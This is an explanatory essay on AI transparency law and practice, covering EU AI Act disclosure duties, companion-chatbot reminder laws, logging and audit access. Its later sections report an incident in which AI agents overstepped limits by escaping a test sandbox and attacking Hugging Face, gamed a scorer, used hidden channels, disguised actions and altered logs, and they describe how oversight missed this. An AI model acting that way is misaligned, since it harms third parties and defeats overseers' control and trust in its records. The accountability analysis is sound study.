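Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets this duty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

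The European Commission approved the text of its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July. The Commission explained in its covering communication (European Commission, 2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. On its official page for the guidelines, last updated on 5 November, the Commission describes them as adopted and offers translations.

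The duty to inform people arises when a system meets four criteria:

1. It is an AI system. An automatic out-of-office email is not.
2. Its provider intends it to interact, which means a two-way exchange. A face-recognition lock on a door only collects data. One question and one reply are enough, and the system may be the one to start.
3. The interaction is direct. If a call-centre worker uses AI to help write replies, the customer is dealing with the worker.
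4. The other party is a human being. Messages that pass only between programs do not count, although Walsh would have included them.

The third criterion still applies when an employee could have stepped in but did not. When a service mixes human and machine replies, the machine's replies need a notice unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them.

The benefits chat meets all four criteria. The refusal letter is different because a caseworker signs and sends it. Article 26(11) of the Act covers such cases by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The European Commission notes that one notice can fulfil both duties.

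The Article 50(1) duty falls on the provider, here the software company. The city can become a provider without intending to, because the term also covers an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissions its own agent and gives it the city's name should therefore expect to be responsible for the notice.

The notice has to reach each person no later than their first interaction, and it must be easy to notice, easy to understand and separate from the surrounding material. The Commission gives "You are interacting with an AI system" as an example for a screen and "This is an AI-powered assistant" for a telephone call. It rejects several common practices when a provider uses them alone:

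- a statement in the terms and conditions, or in a manual;
- the bare word "assistant";
- a general remark such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models);
- a tone or other sound without words.

If children or people with disabilities are likely to use the system, the provider must adapt the notice to them. Any system open to the general public meets this condition.

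The Commission wants to avoid "banner blindness", where people ignore notices that appear everywhere, so it thinks one prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, health and financial advice, complaints handling, and conversations with people who are vulnerable or in distress. A benefits office deals with many such people, so the provider of its AI system should plan for reminders.

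### When the machine is obvious

A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI system. This standard comes from consumer law. The provider works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people it was not intended for, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice. The provider has the burden of showing that the exception applies.

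The European Commission wants providers to use the exception only where there is almost no doubt. People can know that chatbots exist and still not recognise one when they meet it. Experimental evidence supports the Commission. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held short text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time.

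| System | Notice needed? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code-review chatbot open only to professional developers | No | They have no reason to expect a person |
| Internal assistant for trained office staff | No | They know that they are using AI |
| Characters in a single-player video game | No | No other human can be taking part, and this is obvious to every user |
| Chatbot on a website's helpdesk | Yes | Users may take its replies for a person's |
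| Robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal | Yes | Its design leaves room for doubt |
| Realistic avatar in virtual reality | Yes | Children, older people and people with disabilities may not be able to tell |

Under these examples, the applicants' chat needs a notice, but if the city has trained the caseworkers, their screen probably does not. A second exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but not a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public.

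### Agents must name whoever sent them

Agents create a harder problem because they contact people who never chose to use them. An agent might email a landlord to check an applicant's rent. According to the European Commission, providers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and to name the person they act for. If a provider cannot predict whom an agent will meet, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human. The agent should also identify itself to the person who instructs it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

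Knowing that the email came from an AI system may lead the landlord to read it more carefully. Knowing that it came from the city's benefits office is more useful, because the landlord can ring the office to ask whether the request is genuine and complain if it is improper. The Commission suggests that agents could carry verifiable electronic credentials, since a fraudster can falsely claim to write for a city.

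The duty to name a principal has a weaker legal basis than the others. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission interprets it as also requiring the principal to be named, which it justifies by the need for transparency about delegated authority and accountability. A provider could dispute that interpretation in court. A public buyer can avoid this dispute by writing the requirement into the contract.

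### Fines and complaints

A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives its AI Office a limited role, mainly over systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can file a complaint. A system with a correct notice can still be unlawful in other respects, and the Act bans some systems regardless of what their providers disclose.

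### Marking what AI produces

Article 50 also covers AI-generated content. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, and must supply a means of detection. According to a briefing on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, most content should carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark under the accompanying code of practice. A watermark alone is enough for free text, where watermarks are less reliable. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must separately add visible labels to deepfakes and to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Machine-readable marks help people trace a picture that has travelled far from its source,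 but they do not replace the notice in a chat, because the person chatting cannot see them.

### When somebody asks

A notice at the top of the screen does little good if the system later contradicts it. The European Commission therefore expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. Whether it does so depends partly on how its developer trained it.

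Anthropic, an American developer, published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a human. Businesses that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality, but they cannot turn this rule off. A user, however, can set up a story in which Claude plays a human and may later get an in-character answer, because that user already knows the truth. The model has to judge sincerity from text, and it could misjudge a user who began a role-play weeks ago and has since become unsure.

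Diep (2025), in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, tested whether models disclose that they are AI when given a professional role. In 19,200 trials, sixteen open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, played experts and faced questions about their expertise. At the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI in 30.8 per cent of trials, and models playing a neurosurgeon did so in 3.5 per cent. Larger models did not reliably disclose this more often. One with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, did so in 61.4 per cent of trials, and one with 70 billion in 4.1 per cent.

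A model that does not volunteer that it is a machine has not necessarily lied about it, and the audit covers models from 2025 that businesses can alter. The results are still a warning to deployers, because a role such as "You are Sandra, a benefits adviser" is a common way to set up a chatbot. The test is easy to repeat. Before buying, the city can ask the finished agent, running with its real instructions, a few dozen variants of the question, including indirect ones such as "How long have you worked here?" and "Can I speak to you again tomorrow, Sandra?" It should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

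### What people do with the information

Companies have a financial reason not to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. A firm facing a loss on that scale is unlikely to disclose voluntarily, which is the best argument for fines.

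The same bot had matched the company's good salespeople when customers were not told it was a machine, so the customers who hung up were reacting to the label and not to the quality of the call. The Commission wants notices to help people trust a system as much as it deserves, but this notice mostly lowered their trust.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found something similar about cooperation in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. The partner was either a person or a learning program, and the experimenters told participants, sometimes falsely, which it was. Programs that participants believed were human drew more cooperation than real humans did. That advantage disappeared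 when participants believed they were playing a machine, and their bias did not fade as the game went on. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* adds, without giving figures, that consumers may also behave less ethically towards a chatbot when they think the victim is not human. A benefits office should take that possibility seriously, since it depends on applicants reporting their income honestly.

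Persuasion seems to work differently. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was. Describing the AI as an "expert" may have made its message more persuasive. Still, the finding weakens the case for relying on labels to protect voters from large amounts of machine-written argument.

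*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. People rated a reply as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written it, and some chose to wait for a human's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, explains in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) that people want someone who actually shares their pain, and a chatbot "doesn't feel anything with you".

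Telling people that they are dealing with a machine evidently makes them less willing to buy from it or cooperate with it, but has much less effect on whether its arguments convince them. The sales and cooperation experiments date from 2019, when few people had talked at length to a capable chatbot. The effects may be smaller now that many people do so every day.

### Reminders in companion chatbots

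Companion chatbots are a special case because their users usually chose a machine and already know that it is one. More than a quarter of American adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a study that the Harvard Gazette cites. Lawmakers in New York and California fear that users will gradually stop acting on the knowledge that they are talking to a machine, so both states require repeated notices.

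New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a clear notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The rule covers adults as well as children, and it took effect in November 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*.

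California requires repeated notices only for minors. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (AGORA, 2025) requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Operators must remind users they know to be minors every three hours that they are talking to a chatbot, and must also tell them to take a break. In September 2026 the governor signed Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), which replaces the rules for minors. It drops the three-hour interval and requires only that operators reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language suited to a child.

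| | New York | California, 2025 law | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets repeated notices | All users | Known minors | Children |
| How often | At least every three hours | At least every three hours | Periodically |
| What the notice must convey | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human; take a break | The child is dealing with an AI system |
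| Who can enforce it | The attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child if intentional; children who suffer actual harm |

The law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* describes the New York penalty and notes that users themselves cannot sue. California's change also seems to leave a gap. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements become operative only on 1 July. Since the act deletes the old duties towards minors, on its face no Californian statute on companion chatbots will require the three-hour reminder for those six months.

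The wording of the disclosure matters as much as its timing. According to the New York State Senate, an earlier New York bill would have made operators state, in capitals of at least sixteen points, that the companion was a computer program "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section omits this phrase, though commentators still quote it as law. The omission is unfortunate because users already know that a companion is "not a human", and they are more likely to be confused about whether it feels anything for them.

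Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, describes this confusion in an interview for Kokal's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026). Laestadius explains that someone can know a chatbot is not human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. With Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, Laestadius had studied users of Replika, a chatbot that its maker openly sells as an AI companion. Those users formed lasting friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was an AI.

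In their February 2026 opinion paper, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo concluded that compulsory reminders might fail or do harm. Campos-Castillo explains why in an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder that the listener is a machine could deepen dependence. Reminders could also hurt users who draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it is artificial, and someone with nobody else may feel lonelier each time the notice appears. The worst case that Campos-Castillo raises is an isolated person who comes to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality.

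The evidence for harm is indirect, because neither researcher reports an experiment that gave some users reminders and others none. The closest evidence is that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after the chatbot began to behave erratically and broke the illusion, but a companion that suddenly turns strange is a different experience from a short, scheduled notice. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that the researchers accept that reminders may help in some contexts and want research on when to send them and when to pause them. New York's Section 1702 does not provide for a pause, even when a user is in crisis.

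Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that reminders help even people who know they are talking to an AI, because they start to treat it as human anyway and an interruption breaks the process by which they grow attached. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to build in such notices, as Kokal mentions. The argument about interruption also has little direct evidence behind it. If the benefit comes from the interruption, a compulsory break would have the same effect without telling a lonely person that nobody is there. Adam's Law, for example, limits children by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

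A three-hour reminder is probably the weakest of the available tools. Somebody who talks to a companion for twenty minutes ten times a day will see New York's notice once. The new rules for minors go further, towards the first half of Walsh's proposal. From January 2027, New York's October 2026 ban on suggesting to minors that a chatbot is human applies throughout a conversation. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against similar claims. A rule about what the chatbot says between notices covers far more of the conversation than the notices do. For adults, regulators could ask the large operators, which routinely test far more trivial features, to vary the timing and wording of reminders at random and publish the effects on usage and distress.

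### The benefits agent's opening message

Few benefits chats last three hours, so the city's first message has to do most of the work. It could read as follows:

> You are chatting with an AI system, which is a computer program, not a person. The City Benefits Office uses it to answer questions, ask you for documents, look up city records about you and draft a decision on your claim. A member of staff checks the draft and makes the decision. The system can make mistakes, so please check what it writes about you. If you are self-employed, a member of staff will handle your claim instead. Anyone can ask for a member of staff at any time by typing PERSON or ringing the number on this page, and asking will not affect your claim. The Benefits Office is responsible for what this system tells you. You can use the link below to complain or appeal.

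The opening sentence satisfies Article 50(1), and the next one names the office the agent acts for. The rest goes beyond what the Article requires. An applicant who knows only that a machine is answering can be more careful about what to believe and reveal, but may have no choice except to carry on. The word PERSON gives them an alternative, as Walsh's "press 1" would have done, provided that somebody answers. If the wait for a member of staff is three weeks, an applicant with rent due on Friday will stay with the machine. The last paragraph lets the applicant find a responsible human institution without first working out which company built the software.

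The line about self-employment is there because the agent misreads self-employed people's income, as described earlier. It is more useful than the general warning about mistakes because readers learn from it who is at risk and what will happen to their claims. The city should remove the line once the provider has fixed the fault and add a new one when testers find another fault, so someone in the office needs to be responsible for the text.

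The agent should repeat the first sentence in each new session and whenever it asks for bank details or medical evidence, because that is when applicants decide what to hand over. If a caseworker takes over, the chat should show the caseworker's name and that a person is now writing, and then show when the machine returns. Telephone callers need a version of about twenty words, and applicants who read little English need a translation.

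A careful reader of this message still cannot tell whether the agent has understood a particular payslip or why it drafted a refusal. If the agent gave the wrong deadline for an appeal, the applicant cannot prove it three months later unless the office has kept the conversation.

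## Recording how a system is built, changed and used

Suppose the city's agent tells an applicant that they have 60 days to appeal a refusal. The limit is 30 days, so the office rejects the appeal as late. A saved conversation would let the applicant ask the office to reopen the appeal. But it would not stop the agent from misleading the next applicant, because nobody can correct the mistake at its source without knowing where the agent got the figure.

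For that, the office needs the development records that Bryson and Theodorou want developers to keep alongside their logs. They complain that the industry has scandalously neglected the origins of its data and software libraries (ready-made code that programmers reuse), and that some teams don't give developers individual logins or don't record why they changed something.

Someone has to decide which records to keep before anything goes wrong. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how several disciplines understand accountability and traces it to two old practices. Officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year, where a persuasive speech could save them. The steward of an estate had to show an auditor true accounts. A provider that explains a fault without records has to rely on persuasion, as the Athenian officials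 could.

### Tracing one wrong answer

An investigator of the wrong deadline could work back through five records.

| Record | What the investigator finds | What somebody could have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| Log of use | On 9 March, version 3.2 answered "60 days" and took the figure from a guidance page | The office could have checked a sample of answers about appeals |
| Origin of the data | The page is a copy from November, and the city cut the limit to 30 days in January | The city could have told the provider about the new limit |
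| Change record | In October an engineer replaced live look-ups of the city's website with stored copies, to make answers faster, and a manager approved it | The manager could have required a weekly update of the copies |
| Test results | Version 3.2 passed all 40 questions about appeals, because the testers took the correct answers from the same old page | Someone at the benefits office could have written the answers |
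| Access permissions | Eleven people at the office could update the stored pages, and all of them used one login | The office could have made one person responsible, with their own login |

Most of these rows can be traced to a particular decision, and none of the decisions was outrageous. The engineer wanted applicants to get faster answers. The shared login is the real gap, because it means nobody can be held responsible for the stored pages.

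The same records help people who never complained. The office can search the log for everyone who received the 60-day answer since January and reopen their cases.

An ordinary log would still miss part of what an appeal judge needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, software versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or failed oversight. When a caseworker signs a refusal, the agent's log may contain the draft and the signature, but the judge will also want to know which documents the caseworker opened and whether anyone had warned them that the agent handled this type of claim poorly. The city has to record this itself because it happens outside the agent.

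### Behaviour that nobody chose

The agent's other known fault, misreading self-employed people's income, is harder to trace. The log might show that the agent received the right tax return and mistook turnover for profit. Neither its instructions nor its stored documents contain the error. The provider built the agent on a large language model that another company trained, and the error may come from that training. No one decided that the agent should confuse turnover with profit, but an investigator can find out who released it without testing it on enough self-employed claims.

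Bryson and Theodorou maintain that "every aspect of an artefact is a consequence of design decisions". They claim that people can use good records to establish what went wrong and why the system's makers built it in a way that allowed the failure, though they don't claim that it is easy to know what a system is doing.

In August 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, published unusually good evidence for testing this claim. In July, without being told to, agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company then reviewed the records of millions of training and test runs to find where the behaviour came from.

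The review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond the limits set for them. One agent, whose task was to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, and this kind of probing grew more common during one training run. In rare cases agents also learned to exchange messages through channels that OpenAI never meant them to use. OpenAI believes this grew out of training them to cooperate through an official tool.

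OpenAI chose the tasks, the grading and the scale of the training, but not what the agents learned. It understood much of what they had learned only after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. Bryson and Theodorou's claim therefore holds only in a weak form. The agents' behaviour did follow from people's decisions, and a court could reasonably ask who approved a grader that agents could fool. But the claim does not adequately explain control, because people's decisions give them control only over consequences they can foresee or at least notice in time.

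The change record is also becoming less reliable. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the author of a change may be a machine, and the stated reason may be a machine's description of its own work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what outside researchers found in the records of the Hugging Face incident. The agents rarely seemed to intend to deceive humans, but in one of the worst cases an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description. A change record therefore needs the approver's name, the instruction given to the AI system, and the results of tests that someone else set. An approver who hasn't read the code is still answerable for it, but has little control over what it does.

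### Who was watching OpenAI's agents

OpenAI had records of its agents' activity throughout, and some of its staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI's own report.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed an agent doing so |
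| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in |
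| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated, connected it with Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

On 27 June the responders already knew that agents were using an improvised message board. When tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. More detailed logs would probably not have changed much on 27 June. The company needed a rule to stop the test after such an alert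 until somebody could explain it.

OpenAI has since adopted something close to that rule. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate already knowing what the agents had done. The monitoring also relies partly on written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, which may not reflect the real causes of the model's behaviour.

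OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine the records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

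The transcripts also contained evidence of motive. METR concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report, which came out the same day and drew on METR's work, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Greenblatt mentions the search for solutions as a lesser motive. METR's account is probably more reliable, since its researchers analysed the reasons that agents gave for joining. But careful readers of overlapping records reached different conclusions about the cause, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Keeping answers away from agents would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

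Some of the records were false. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent disguised what it was doing at least once, although the cases that METR saw were small experiments. Agents also altered some activity logs. According to Greenblatt, the researchers did not see them alter the source of the transcripts, at least between 7 and 13 July. The investigation depended on keeping that source separate from the agents. The city should insist on the same separation, so that the benefits agent cannot change or delete its own log, and should hold its own copy that the provider cannot edit.

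The length of the transcripts was another limit, because METR had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". An office that logs everything may also find that its staff don't have time to read the logs.

### Who may demand the records

METR saw these records because OpenAI let it. OpenAI also decided which dates were covered, and the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Some governments can now demand records, or have persuaded companies to give access to them.

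| Rule | Records | Who gets them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Mainly national authorities | From 2 December 2027 for systems such as the benefits agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation of the model and a summary of its training content | The European Commission's AI Office and companies that build on the model; the public gets the summary | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
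| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | The public; incident reports go to the state | Since 1 January 2026 |
| White House Accord | Whatever the outside auditors examine | The auditors | Auditors due by 31 December 2026; voluntary |

Under the AI Act, systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the names of the people who verified a match. The benefits agent's provider must therefore work out for itself which events to record.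 Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be less time than an appeal takes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the city more time by delaying the duties, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agent that goes live in January 2027 could therefore run for more than three years without the logs that the Act will require. But a city that relies on this exemption will have to show that the design has not changed significantly, which is hard to do without a record of versions.

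National market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only when member states have set up these authorities. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office can inspect business premises, appoint independent auditors, demand explanations of a system and order a company to retain documents, for the systems it supervises itself. It can fine a company that resists up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

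The developer of the large language model underneath the agent has separate duties. It must keep technical documentation, give the agent's provider the information needed to build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the 2026 changes did not postpone these duties. The Commission can now request documents from the developer, evaluate the model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to the same limit that a large company faces for breaching Article 50.

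These powers may not cover unreleased models, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, goes further inside companies in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of their models. They must also publish a framework for managing such risks and a report with each new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.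 However, its definition of a critical incident depends largely on injury, death or catastrophic risk, so it is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. The act also gives the state no general power to inspect a company's files.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

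Companies will also choose and pay these auditors, which may compromise their independence. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their staff. In 2025, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32 per cent of Transluce's revenue, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6 per cent. Publishing these figures does not make an evaluator independent, but it helps regulators know where to be careful when they read its findings. The Accord's auditors should disclose as much about their own funding.

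### What companies choose to publish

Companies' voluntary disclosures became less complete between 2024 and 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main model. The average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

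The team changed the indicators for 2025, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, so part of the fall may reflect harder questions. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. An investigator would need these records to examine the self-employment fault. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. With such overlap, as with the old guidance page in the city's tests, a system can pass because the test and the answers share a source, and still be unreliable.

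Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than those selling to consumers. This may be because business customers ask harder questions before they sign, which would be encouraging for a city negotiating a contract. But the Index counts only what companies make public, so it does not measure how well they monitor their agents or keep internal records.

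### Secrecy and security

Some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how the agents broke into Hugging Face could help the next attacker, and competitors would want to see a developer's training methods. The log of a benefits chat contains bank details and medical evidence. These risks justify limiting who can read a record, but they don't justify failing to keep one.

The newer laws follow roughly this approach. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the removals and keep the full version for five years. Under the European Union's amended rules, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority without the public seeing it. The AI Office must respect business secrets when it opens its case files to a company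 under investigation, but it may use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. It must publish its decisions.

Without such rules, the company decides what counts as a secret. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that its researchers worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their findings. This is a strong argument for a legal right of access, because investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to soften their reports.

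Companies can also withhold too much on security grounds. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report on the attack its agents carried out contains no computer code and omits the instructions that its researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face, the victim, had published its own report four weeks earlier, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. It evidently thought it safe to disclose more technical detail than OpenAI did.

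METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's own investigation. Engineers are also looking for ways to check a company's claims without seeing its secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof might one day confirm which version of a model a company ran, but it would not explain why the model made an error such as misreading a tax return.

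In the meantime, the city can use its contract to require the provider to announce each new version, with the reason for it and the name of whoever approved it, and to report test results separately for each type of claim. The contract can also require the provider to admit an auditor chosen by the city and bound by confidentiality. The provider may have good reasons to withhold its source code, but they would not justify refusing to tell the city which version answered an applicant on 9 March.

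## Making a system's reasoning visible

The benefits office can use the logs to explain why the appeal deadline was wrong, but not why the agent misread the tax returns, because the misreading happens inside the agent, after it receives the document and before it writes the draft.

The three main ways engineers can show that middle step are to display a plan people wrote in advance, to calculate an explanation of a trained model's output afterwards, and to let people read the text a language model writes as it works. Some of these methods provide stronger evidence than others, and a buyer who accepts one in place of another can be badly misled.

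### Displaying a written plan

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, describe R5, a cheap robot on tracks that searches a space for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. They used Behaviour Oriented Design, Bryson's method for ranking a system's goals, to write a plan with six goals, which they call drives.

| Drive, highest priority first | When it takes over | What the robot does |
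|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is near an obstacle and has been awake for long enough | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect motors | The motors draw too much current, for instance because the robot has jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving so look | The robot is moving without scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
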